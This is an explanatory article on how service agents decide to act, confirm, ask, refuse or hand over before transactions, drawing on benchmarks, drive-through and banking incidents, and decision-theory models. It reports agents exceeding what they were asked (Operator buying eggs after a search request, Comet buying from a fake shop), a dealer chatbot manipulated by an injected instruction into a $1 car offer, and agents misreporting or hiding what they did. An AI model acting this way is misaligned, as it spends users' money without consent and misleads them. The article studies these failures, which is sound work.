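# When a Conversational Agent Should Confirm, Ask or Refuse in Transactions with Real Consequences

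## The choices an agent has before it commits a transaction

A conversational agent is a computer program that communicates with people in ordinary language, by voice or in writing. Early customer-service agents mostly answered questions, such as when a shop closes or where a parcel is. Businesses have since enabled them to carry out requests too, such as charging a card or cancelling a ticket. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) calls such steps "backend writes" because they change the firm's records. An error in one of these steps can result in a wrong refund or a seat on the wrong flight.

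A commit action is a step that changes something outside the conversation, such as placing an order or sending a payment. Just before this step, the agent can go ahead, confirm the plan with the customer, ask for something it lacks, refuse, or hand the conversation to a human employee, and any of these five choices can be a mistake.

Three everyday transactions illustrate most of the difficulty. A driver orders burgers over a drive-through loudspeaker while the passengers change their minds. Little money is at stake, but the kitchen starts cooking almost at once. A bank customer says, "Move four hundred to savings." An airline passenger wants to switch flights on a ticket whose fare rules forbid any change. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses the flight change to test customer-service agents, with one language model playing the customer and another acting as the agent, backed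 by a made-up reservations database.

### From the customer's words to a tool call

When the bank customer phones, the agent is usually a chain of separate programs, which *MTVA-Bench* (2026) calls a cascade. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A large language model reads that text along with its operating instructions and a list of tools, then produces words for a synthetic voice to speak, tool calls, or both. A tool is a function in the business's software, which the model calls by writing the function's name and arguments. For a transfer, the arguments are the amount, the account to take the money from and the account to put it in. A chat agent works the same way without the recogniser and the voice. Some newer voice agents feed the sound straight into a single model. According to *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this can preserve cues such as tone that a transcript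 loses, but it makes the model's decisions harder to inspect.

The operating instructions contain the domain policy, which is the business's written rules on what the agent may do and what it must do first. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, report that in commercial use these rules can reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that leading models of the time did not follow policy documents reliably. The tools enforce some of the rules. In *τ-bench*, they return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. But the airline's software does not check whether a ticket allows changes, so only the language model's own reading of the policy can prevent a forbidden change.

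The request "Move four hundred to savings" can go wrong at every step. For example, the speech recogniser may write "five hundred". Xu and colleagues note that recognition errors vary greatly in their consequences. A wrong number or name can change the whole operation, whereas a garbled "please" does no harm. Recognition errors can also cause problems before any transaction begins. *τ-Voice* (2026) gives the example of a caller who fails the identity check because the agent mishears their name over background noise. Even when the caller spells the name out, the agent may put the letters together incorrectly.

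The customer may not have finished speaking. A pause after "savings" could mark the end of the request or come just before "no, make it three hundred". Xu and colleagues distinguish whether the speech has stopped from whether there is enough evidence for anything further to depend on the current interpretation. They use "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. This boundary can come before the commit action itself, so the agent may already have prepared a transfer when the customer interrupts. It may then stop speaking but let the transfer go ahead, because stopping the voice and cancelling the action are separate decisions. The agent also can't tell from the words alone who spoke. The voice might belong to someone else in the room, and even a correctly recognised account holder may lack the authority for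 a particular operation.

Even when the agent has the right text and the right speaker, a request to move money to "savings" may fit two accounts and leave out where the money should come from. The model still has to fill in every argument, and it can pair the correct amount with the wrong account. It then has to report the result truthfully. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests a fictional bank's phone agent, which can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a customer's card. Its grader compares what the agent told the caller with what happened in the database, and catches faults such as announcing a change that the agent never made.

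### Reading, committing and undoing

Much of what an agent does on a call, such as looking up an order or searching for flights, changes nothing. In the airline domain of *τ-bench*, six tools write to the database and seven do not. Chen and colleagues use this difference in their system. In sessions that the system classes as complex, the agent sends messages and reads records freely, and pauses for a further check only before it writes.

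Reading still carries risk. An agent that recites a balance to the wrong caller changes no record, but nobody can take the information back. So it also matters whether a step can be undone. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further step can remedy at a cost (cancelling a booked ticket for a fee), and those that cannot be remedied, such as a settled payment. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) add a class for mistakes that need a person or an outside process to correct, and suggest how freely an agent should act in each class. The last column applies their classes to banking and travel.

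| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Looking up a balance |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | Moving money between a customer's own accounts |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
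| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Cancelling a bank card |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Never without explicit authorisation | Reading account details to a stranger |

Few actions can be undone as fully as they appear. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the power to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party who has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A flight change can easily fail the second condition, since the airline may have sold the old seat. Later events can also prevent a clean reversal. In experiments with an agent's file edits, restoring the saved original erased a later edit in all eight trials that included one. Similarly, if an agent reverses a bank transfer after an hour, a rent payment may already have bounced.

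Sorting tools into these classes also takes judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed part of their draft register of tools, with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft in only 75 of 148 cases and were more severe in 67. Software that uses such labels to decide when to seek approval will therefore seek it in different cases depending on who rated the tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive, and a program can use these marks to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. An unmarked tool counts as potentially destructive. The marks are only hints, though, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

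Agents also seem to behave differently when an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose lookup tool cut its results short, so that they could miss a second record matching the request. Agents acted more often when the action was reversible, and they said little about it. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user in at most half of the runs in which they had acted. With an irreversible cancellation, one model mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through. Such a warning is honest but comes too late to be useful, because a confirmation or question counts as a check only if it reaches the customer before the commit action.

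### Misunderstanding, non-understanding and ambiguity

Speech researchers have long distinguished two ways a machine can fail to understand a person. In a non-understanding, the agent has no usable interpretation and detects this. In a misunderstanding, it has a wrong interpretation and no sign of the error. Danieli's *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* gives examples of both from calls to DIALOGOS, a telephone service for Italian railway timetables in the 1990s. One caller's halting question was lost in background noise. The system produced no interpretation, apologised and asked for the two cities again. Another caller asked to go to Roma, but the recogniser returned Arona, another place name. The system replied, "To Arona. What is your point of departure?"

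The reply contained an implicit confirmation, in which the system repeated what it had understood as part of its next question. The caller could object without being asked to, and did. In a third call, the recogniser turned "da Pisa alle otto" (from Pisa at eight) into Pisa Aeroporto, the airport station. The system repeated this in its next question, but the caller answered without correcting it. The mistake became apparent only at an explicit confirmation, when the system stated the whole journey and waited for a yes or no.

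Non-understandings tend to be the lesser problem, because the agent can respond to them as soon as they happen. *DialPort* (2016) describes the usual approach, in which the agent uses confirmations for possible misunderstandings and a range of responses, starting with "can you repeat that?", for non-understandings. A misunderstanding looks the same to the agent as a correct understanding, so an agent that checks only when something seems wrong will miss it.

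Doubt about what the customer said is different from doubt about what the customer meant. If a lorry drowns out half the amount, the agent may have missed what the customer said, and asking for a repeat helps. If the customer has two savings accounts, the agent may hear every word correctly and still not know where to send the money. Asking for a repeat then produces the same words, which still don't identify the account. A read-back, in which the agent repeats the details for the customer to check, doesn't help either, because "four hundred to savings" sounds correct to a customer who is thinking of one particular account. In text chat the words stay on the screen, so the agent can't mishear them. It has to clarify the meaning because, as *CoPrUS* (2024) argues, a request to repeat is not enough.

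### Five choices that do different work

Any of the five choices can be the right response to the bank customer's sentence, depending on the circumstances. If the line is clear and the customer has one current account, one savings account and plenty of money, the agent should act and report what it did. If noise covered part of the amount and the recogniser still returned "four hundred", the agent should confirm: "Four hundred dollars to your savings account, is that right?" Confirming checks an interpretation the agent already has. If the customer has two savings accounts, the agent has no single interpretation to check, so it should ask a clarification question to get the missing information: "The holiday account or the house account?"

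Now suppose the savings account is a fixed-term deposit that accepts no new money until it matures. The request is clear, but nothing the customer could add would make it possible, so the agent should refuse and tell the customer. Or suppose the caller is the account holder's daughter, acting under a power of attorney that does not appear in the agent's records. The agent can neither approve nor refuse her request, so it should hand over the conversation, with its context, to an employee who can check the papers and decide.

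Using one choice where another is needed does damage. If a customer has two savings accounts and the agent asks "Four hundred to savings, yes?", the customer will say yes and the agent still won't know which account to use. The airline passenger with the unchangeable ticket might confirm every detail of the new flight, but the fare rule would still forbid the change. In *τ-bench*, the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The same airline policy also distinguishes refusals from transfers. No employee can change the number of passengers on a booking, so the agent should refuse that request, because a transfer would only make the caller wait for the same answer. The agent should transfer a caller who wants to cancel a trip after flying part of it, because that cancellation is beyond the agent's own authority.

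Other researchers divide up the choices differently. *When2Call* (2025) has models choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that they cannot help and answering directly, with problems designed so that any direct answer is made up. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a missing detail calls for a question, a risky step without adequate justification calls for explicit confirmation, and a contradictory request calls for a refusal with an explanation. It also warns against treating a changed mind as a contradiction, since an agent trained that way would refuse whenever a customer departed from an earlier expectation. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes verification and trial runs, which are part of the agent's preparation and need not involve the customer. A prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) tells the agent to ask only about what the user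 intends, never about data that its tools can retrieve. Under this rule, a bank's agent should not ask how many savings accounts the customer has.

Asking and confirming often overlap in live conversation. "Blue is available; would you like me to make that change?" both offers an option and seeks permission, and a reply of "the blue one" might be a choice, an authorisation or both. When Li, Li and Cheng (2026) labelled the steps of retail agents' conversations in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, they could not reliably separate requests for a value from requests for authorisation. They merged the two under one label and acknowledged that the label alone cannot establish that the customer gave explicit consent.

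The domain policy can also rule out a choice. Both businesses in *τ-bench* require the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before any action that updates the database, so the agent may never make an update immediately, however clear the request. Skipping that step would be under-checking, which means acting when the agent should have confirmed, asked, refused or handed over. Over-checking means doing any of those when the transaction should simply have gone through. Chen and colleagues found over-checking common enough to add a safeguard for agents that ask for confirmation again after the customer has approved the plan.

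Calibrated checking means checking more often only when an error is more likely or would be more serious. Zhang and colleagues compare two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong: a search, which the agent can easily repeat, and a transfer, which nobody can reverse.

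## What has gone wrong in ordering, banking and booking

Most publicly known cases of agents checking too little or too much come from fast-food drive-throughs, partly because customers film the mistakes. Banks and travel companies hold the records of their failures in call recordings and complaint files, so outsiders mostly learn of those failures through regulators, journalists and lawsuits.

### Strange orders at the loudspeaker

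In August 2025 the fast-food chain Taco Bell said it was rethinking its voice agent after a run of embarrassing videos. In the most famous one, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water and "seemingly crashed the system", according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. A Cybernews article collected by the AI Incident Database describes the loudspeaker cutting out before an employee takes over. IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* explains the request as a trick for reaching a person, and mentions a clip titled "How to Bypass AI".

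An order like this calls for a refusal or a handover, and a limit on quantities would be enough to trigger either. The customer did eventually get a person, but the clip can't show whether the software chose to hand over, whether it broke down, or whether an employee listening on a headset decided to step in. It also can't show whether the order reached the kitchen or the till. Stone (2025), in *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation*, wrote that the system had been caught "dutifully processing" the water order, but this doesn't fit the descriptions of the clip, in which the agent goes quiet and a human steps in.

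Upworthy describes a similar video in which the handover was clearly deliberate. A man said "One thousand waters", the agent replied "Let me get a team member to help you", and the man then placed a normal order with an employee. The agent was right to hand over, even though the customer was manipulating it.

It is unclear whose software failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274* names a system made by Omilia, a voice-software company, but labels the link as alleged. Restaurant Dive connects the prank orders with a different agent, which Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, built with Nvidia's tools and put into about 500 restaurants.

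Another Taco Bell video shows the opposite fault, over-checking. A customer asks for a large Mountain Dew, and the agent keeps replying, "and what will you drink with that?", though the customer has already answered. The Daily Dot's *'100% valid crash out'* (2024) covered the clip that November, nine months before the company's rethink, and the BBC later counted over 21.5 million views of a copy on Instagram. Perhaps the agent had entered the Mountain Dew as a separate item and still had an empty drink slot in a combo meal. Whatever the cause, it should have accepted the drink or, after hearing the same answer twice, called an employee.

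Taco Bell's response was mostly about when staff should take over from the agent. Its chief digital and technology officer, Dane Mathews, told The Wall Street Journal that people are sometimes better placed to take orders, especially when a restaurant is busy. He said the company would coach its teams on when to use the agent, monitor it or step in, which leaves much of the decision to staff. The company also told the BBC that the agent had successfully processed two million orders, though "successfully" could mean that customers got the right food or only that the orders went through.

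McDonald's had similar trouble earlier. It began working with IBM on automated ordering in 2021, extended the trial to more than 100 US restaurants and ended it in 2024. Fortune (2023) listed some unwanted items that customers had received: nine sweet teas, two pats of butter, four sides of ketchup and a caramel sundae. Popular Science's *AI is coming to a Taco Bell drive-thru near you* adds 260 McNuggets and ice cream topped with bacon.

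These orders lacked an effective explicit confirmation. Asking "Nine sweet teas, is that right?" takes a couple of seconds and would stop most such mistakes. An unusual quantity is also a good reason to ask, even if the speech recogniser's confidence score is high. Short clips often start after the first error, so they can't prove that the agent never read the order back. Popular Science mentions "receipts" for the McNuggets, whereas the BBC says only that hundreds of dollars' worth were added to an order. Neither report establishes that anyone paid for them.

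The videos may not have ended the trial either. The BBC links the withdrawal to misinterpreted orders, but McDonald's said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that the work with IBM had given it confidence that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future". The company is now testing a new system.

Confirmation is useless if the agent can't accept a correction. Sataua (2026) reports in *Who's taking your fast-food order?* that Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurant operations, phoned a local pizzeria for one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI assistant insisted that he wanted two pizzas, even after he had corrected it several times. He found no easy way to reach a person and eventually went to the restaurant, where employees told him that the system had a bug. Susskind had caught the misunderstanding at once, but the agent needed a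 way to transfer him to an employee.

### Sales and purchases that nobody meant to make

In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then said he wanted a new Chevrolet Tahoe and had a budget of one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. It should have refused. Asking for confirmation would not have helped, because the customer would have confirmed. The chatbot had no tool for selling a car, so no commit action took place and the visitor never got a Tahoe for a dollar.

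Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could buy things. Early in 2017 a six-year-old girl in Texas talked to her family's Echo speaker about a dollhouse and biscuits, and both arrived at the house. A San Diego television presenter covering the story repeated the girl's request on air, and viewers then complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

The presenter's sentence and the child's order involved different failures. Amazon said at the time that Alexa asks for a spoken "yes" before it completes a purchase, so the presenter's sentence alone should not have bought anything, and Alexa may only have "tried to order". The explicit confirmation probably worked in that case, but it offered little protection against the child's order, because a six-year-old can say yes too. The agent needed confirmation from the account holder, for example through the spoken code that Amazon offered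 as an optional setting.

Newer agents operate a web browser for the customer, which lets them shop almost anywhere. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browsing agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for about $31, including fees and a tip.

This is the clearest recorded case of under-checking. Fowler had asked only for a search, but the agent made a purchase. OpenAI had told users that Operator would seek approval before submitting an order, and later acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The case is better documented than the drive-through clips because Fowler kept a record of his request and saw the charge on his card. But it is one purchase by an early version of one product, so it doesn't show how often Operator skipped the approval step.

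Failing to confirm a purchase can cost the customer more when the shop is fraudulent. In August 2025 Guardio, a company that sells browser security, built a fake Walmart website and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the tester's saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others it treated the site as suspicious and stopped, or left the checkout to the tester. Asking "Shall I buy this watch?" might not have helped much, since the customer did want a watch. A useful confirmation would have named the seller's web address, and the best choice was to refuse. Guardio has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its runs still show that Comet did not check consistently when given the same instruction.

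Travel has produced fewer public cases of this kind. The best-known dispute, Moffatt v. Air Canada, was about a chatbot's wrong advice on a refund, not a booking it had made.

### Banks and the missing way out

Most of the documented problems in banking involve agents that do too little. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It described customers who kept getting the same unhelpful answers and could not reach an employee. It also warned that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is disputing a transaction, especially if the software relies on particular words.

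That second failure can cost a customer money even though the chatbot never moves any. If a customer writes "I never bought this" and the chatbot replies with general information about reading statements, it has misunderstood a request to investigate a charge. It should ask whether the customer wants to dispute the charge, or transfer them to someone who can open a case. The Bureau drew on complaints and market research, which show that these problems occur but not what share of conversations they affect. Chatbots in 2023 were also much weaker than current ones.

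A handover also needs someone available to take the call. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice agent on its phone lines. The bank said the agent had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that managers had to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. The dispute shows how a bank can overestimate the number of calls that an agent will finish without help, though it doesn't show that the agent handled any particular call badly.

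### How often staff step in

Viral clips don't show how often orders go wrong, because people film and post the errors they find funny and rarely the dull ones. If 7% of two million orders were wrong, that would be 140,000 wrong meals, and the public would have seen only a handful of them.

Intouch Insight sends paid shoppers to restaurants posing as ordinary customers. For its *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers made 40 visits in January 2025 to each of three chains, at locations where they confirmed that a voice agent was in use. Each shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink, and asked for a change to one of them. The agent completed the order alone on 89 of the 120 visits. An employee had to help or take over on 26 (22%). Of the shoppers who were switched to an employee, 42% attributed the switch to a glitch in the AI.

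The study shows each of the three chains' rates beside the chain's logo, and The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives the chain's name for each rate. The table adds the visit counts that the percentages imply and a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced the observed one.

| Chain | Visits | Staff stepped in | 95% interval | Accurate orders | Shoppers who found it "easy and smooth" |
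|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 40 | 1 (3%) | under 1% to 13% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 40 | 12 (30%) | 18% to 45% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 40 | 13 (33%) | 20% to 48% | 80% | 23% |

So the study doesn't establish a difference between Taco Bell and Wendy's. The gap between Bojangles and the other two is too large to attribute to chance alone, but the intervals are calculated as if 40 visits in one month represent a whole chain, and they may not.

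A low intervention rate can mean that the agent understands people well, or that it carries on when it should fetch someone. At Bojangles, staff stepped in on only one of 40 visits (3%), but about nine orders were wrong, so at least eight wrong orders went through without anyone taking over. Taco Bell's staff intervened on 12 visits, and only about three of its orders were wrong. The Next Web treats Bojangles' 3% as evidence that its supplier, Hi Auto, has the more mature technology, but leaves out the accuracy figures, in which Bojangles comes last. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* points out the same mismatch between intervention and accuracy without naming the chain.

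Accuracy is also a rough measure of checking because it is based on the food the customer received, so a cook's mistake, such as forgetting the sauce, counts against the agent. It is fairer to compare agents with people than with a perfect score. People got 89% of orders right in Intouch Insight's 2024 study of ordinary drive-throughs, compared with 83% across the three chains with voice agents. In 65% of the inaccurate orders at those chains, the agent had failed to deal with the requested change.

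The shoppers' comments describe specific failures that the percentages don't show. One agent added five salads to an order, and the shopper had to speak up before an employee confirmed that the shopper wanted only one. Another told a shopper that light ice was unavailable for a Dr Pepper and dropped the drink instead of asking whether normal ice would do. A third asked for the order every few seconds while the customer was still reading the menu.

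A second sample gives the most direct evidence that handovers help. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covered another 120 visits to restaurants with voice agents that June and July. When the agent took the whole order, 81% of orders were accurate, compared with 95% when an employee finished an order the agent had begun. Such handovers happened on 21% of visits, or only about 25 orders, so one more mistake would have lowered their accuracy by about four points. Orders weren't randomly assigned to the two groups either, but staff mostly stepped in for customisations, questions and unavailable items, which are harder than average, so the comparison may well understate how much they helped.

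Shoppers hardly seemed to mind the errors. At the restaurants with voice agents, 97% were satisfied overall but only 83% of orders were accurate, so at least 14% of shoppers received an inaccurate order and were still satisfied. Intouch Insight suggests speed and novelty as reasons. A restaurant that judges its agent by satisfaction scores will therefore miss most of the under-checking. Shoppers also had to repeat themselves more often with voice agents, on 34% of visits compared with 22% in the main study.

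Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) reports on visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, again 40 per chain. By the summer of 2026, accuracy at the restaurants with voice agents had risen to 90.8%, from 82.5% a year before. The agent took some or all of the order on 92 of the 120 visits. It completed 77 of those orders alone, but not the other 15 (16%).

The 90.8% accuracy rate seems to include the 28 visits on which the agent took no part of the order, because it corresponds to 109 visits out of 120 and to no whole number out of 92. The agents' own accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat something, and 21.7% found the agent difficult. One who wanted chili with a combo meal got the default fries as well. This was a far smaller mistake than 260 McNuggets, but the customer wrote that they had "received and paid for an extra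 side".

Other published rates conflict with these. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports, citing QSR Magazine's 2026 report, that agents at the same three chains completed 40% of orders without an employee. Intouch Insight's counts give 64% of all visits, or 84% of visits in which the agent took part. The two sources may be counting different things, and until someone explains the gap, neither source's figures are strong evidence on their own.

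### Deployment in late 2026

Bad publicity in 2025 slowed voice ordering but did not stop it. By October 2026, Taco Bell was running Omilia's agent at more than 890 drive-throughs in 38 states, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The company told Restaurant Dive that it remains committed to expanding. Hi Auto says its agent works in about 1,000 restaurants across four countries and handles more than 100 million orders a year.

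The burger chain Checkers and Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month by voice agent and plans to have the system in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. PYMNTS reports that the number of orders needing an employee has halved since January. This would be an improvement if accuracy held steady or rose over the same months, but fewer interventions can also mean more mistakes go uncorrected, as Bojangles' results show.

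McDonald's plans to try again on a larger scale. In 2027 it intends to start installing ArchIQ in its US restaurants, with a voice agent, Archy, that takes orders in English and Spanish. The company says Archy is more than 90% accurate, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). That would be close to the accuracy of human order-takers in the Intouch Insight studies, if both measured the same thing. ArchIQ will also weigh bags before they leave the window. This can catch a missing burger but not an order the agent misheard, because if the kitchen packs exactly what the agent entered, the bag will have the expected weight.

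Chick-fil-A has decided to keep employees at the drive-through instead of using voice agents, although it is exploring AI behind the scenes. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, gave hospitality as the reason and did not mention errors.

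## Weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a check

Every check has a small cost, while an occasional mistake causes a large loss. To compare the two, let q be the chance that the agent has the request wrong and L the loss if it then acts. Let c be the cost of a check, mostly a few seconds of people's time, and d the chance that the check catches an error.

If the agent acts at once, it loses L in a fraction q of cases, so acting costs qL on average. If it confirms first, it pays c every time and still loses L whenever the request was wrong and the customer didn't notice. Confirming therefore costs c + q(1 − d)L, which is less than qL when

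q × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. Put another way, the agent should confirm once q exceeds c/(dL).

The more expensive a mistake is, the lower the chance of error at which the agent should confirm. Suppose a check costs $0.10 and catches 80% of errors. If a mistake on a burger order costs $4, the agent should confirm when its chance of being wrong exceeds about 3.1%. If a mistake on a bank transfer costs $2,000, the threshold is 1 in 16,000, so the agent should almost always confirm.

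If customers stop listening and the check catches only 20% of errors, the threshold for the burger order rises to 12.5%. At a 5% chance of error, confirming the order would now cost 26 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for acting without confirming. The threshold for the transfer also rises, but only to 1 in 4,000, so the agent should still confirm it.

The rule treats each check as separate, so it understates the harm of checking too often. Customers may stop listening because the agent confirms everything, so a needless question about ketchup can make a later question about the order total less effective. The rule also omits the time it takes to correct an error after the customer spots it, which can be included by subtracting the cost of that time from L.

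The value of d depends on the kind of doubt as well as on the customer's attention. For the customer with two savings accounts, d is close to zero for a yes-or-no confirmation and much higher for a question about which account they mean.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

People set such thresholds before language models existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental Microsoft assistant for the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

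Horvitz gave each choice two values between 0 and 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when the user doesn't. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants it and 0.4 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants it and 0.7 if not. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected value of each choice is a straight line, and the best choice at any probability is the one with the highest line. With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing below a probability of 30%, ask between 30% and 80%, and act above 80%.

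The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves.

An agent can also do nothing, which suits speech that it merely overhears, such as passengers arguing about fries. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, built this option into a system called Quartet. It estimated separately whether the user was addressing it, whether it had heard the words correctly, whether it had understood the user's goal, and whether the two were still engaged in the same task. The evidence included the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the user was facing the camera. In one demonstration, Quartet ignored a lecturer who was talking to the audience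 and responded when the lecturer turned back to ask for a slide.

Separating these doubts also helps the agent choose the right check. When the problem was most likely with the words, Quartet said that it might have misheard and asked the user to repeat them. When the problem was most likely with the goal, it asked the user to confirm its best guess. In another demonstration, the user kept rejecting those guesses, and after the third turn troubleshooting became a better choice than another confirmation. The pizzeria's agent that kept insisting on two pizzas needed a rule like this. But Paek and Horvitz only showed example conversations and didn't measure whether Quartet made fewer errors than a simpler system.

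In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the quantities. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and generates possible answers to a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeds the cost of asking. For a simple confirmation, that improvement is q × d × L.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Because the calculation includes both the stakes and the cost of a question, it doesn't have to be retuned when either changes, as a fixed confidence threshold does. The researchers chose the cost of a question themselves, but a business would have to estimate it.

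### Planning several turns ahead

All these rules evaluate one check at a time, so they can stop checking too early. Suppose a bank's agent is 90% sure that a caller wants to pay Ann and not Dan, and paying the wrong person costs $100. The line is so bad that the agent mishears one answer in five. If it asks and hears "Dan", Ann is still more likely, at about 69%. The agent would therefore pay Ann whatever it heard, so the one-step rule gives the question no value. The agent pays Ann at once, with an average loss of $10.

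But if the agent hears "Dan" twice, Dan becomes likelier, at 64%. Suppose it asks once, and asks again only if it hears "Dan" the first time. Its average cost falls to about $7.33, including ten cents per question. (This assumes that the two mishearings are independent, which they may not be if the caller's accent is the cause.)

Jason Williams and Steve Young's 2007 dialogue manager could find plans like this. It kept a probability for each thing the user might want, revised these probabilities after every utterance, and chose actions for their expected effect on the rest of the conversation. It used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions made without seeing the true situation directly. This suits speech because a system cannot reliably detect its own recognition errors, as *A case study of applying decision theory in the real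 world* (Williams, 2010) points out.

*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) calls exact solutions computationally intractable, so practical systems have to approximate. Paek and Horvitz used the simplest approximation, evaluating only the next question and repeating the calculation after the answer. That is probably good enough for a burger order, where one clear answer usually resolves the uncertainty. Another limitation is that the early evidence of benefits came from what Williams calls "toy" systems.

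Planning checks in advance matters more when a request takes many steps. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers then wrote a program that weighs the time each extra check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the last step to decide where the checks should go.

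In a trial with 48 participants and a simulated agent, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. The comparison doesn't show that the calculated schedule is better than checking every few steps. The model also counts only time and assumes the agent can redo a bad step.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible action can limit every correction that follows. If the agent buys a non-refundable flight for the wrong week and then books a hotel and a car to match, the loss from the first mistake includes all three bookings. Checking the whole itinerary at the end would be too late. So L, the loss from a mistaken flight purchase, should include the later bookings likely to depend on it. Planning can also make some checks unnecessary. If the agent will read back a whole burger order before the kitchen starts,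 confirming each item along the way adds little.

### Undoing instead of confirming

A business can also reduce L by having the agent act, tell the customer what it has done, and leave some time to cancel. If a customer with a wrong order notices and cancels in time with probability u, at no further cost, the average loss from an error falls from L to (1 − u)L.

The table compares this undo window with a confirmation, again using made-up numbers. A check still costs $0.10 and catches 80% of errors. The undo window costs nothing to provide, and half of the customers with a wrong transaction cancel it during that window.

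| Choice | Average cost for a $4 order, 5% chance of error | Average cost for a $2,000 transfer, 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Confirm, then act | $0.14 | $4.10 |
| Act with an undo window | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Confirm, then act with an undo window | $0.12 | $2.10 |

For the burger, the window alone is best, because it catches half of the errors without requiring anything from customers whose orders are right. For the transfer, a confirmation helps more than the window alone, and using both is better still. The last row probably overstates the benefit of using both, since a customer who didn't listen to the question may not read the notification either.

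A cancellation window has to delay the action itself. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's outside effects, such as messages, until it has validated the whole transaction. The system can cancel an effect by not releasing it, but after release it can only try to compensate for the damage. Similarly, a bank that waits ten minutes before sending a payment can still stop it during that time, while one that sends the money immediately can only ask the recipient to return it.

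Waiting has drawbacks too. A kitchen that holds every order for a minute will have a longer queue, and a customer may need a payment to arrive immediately. Zhai and colleagues point out that how much of a task an agent can roll back depends on its tools, so a business can work this out before any customer calls. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

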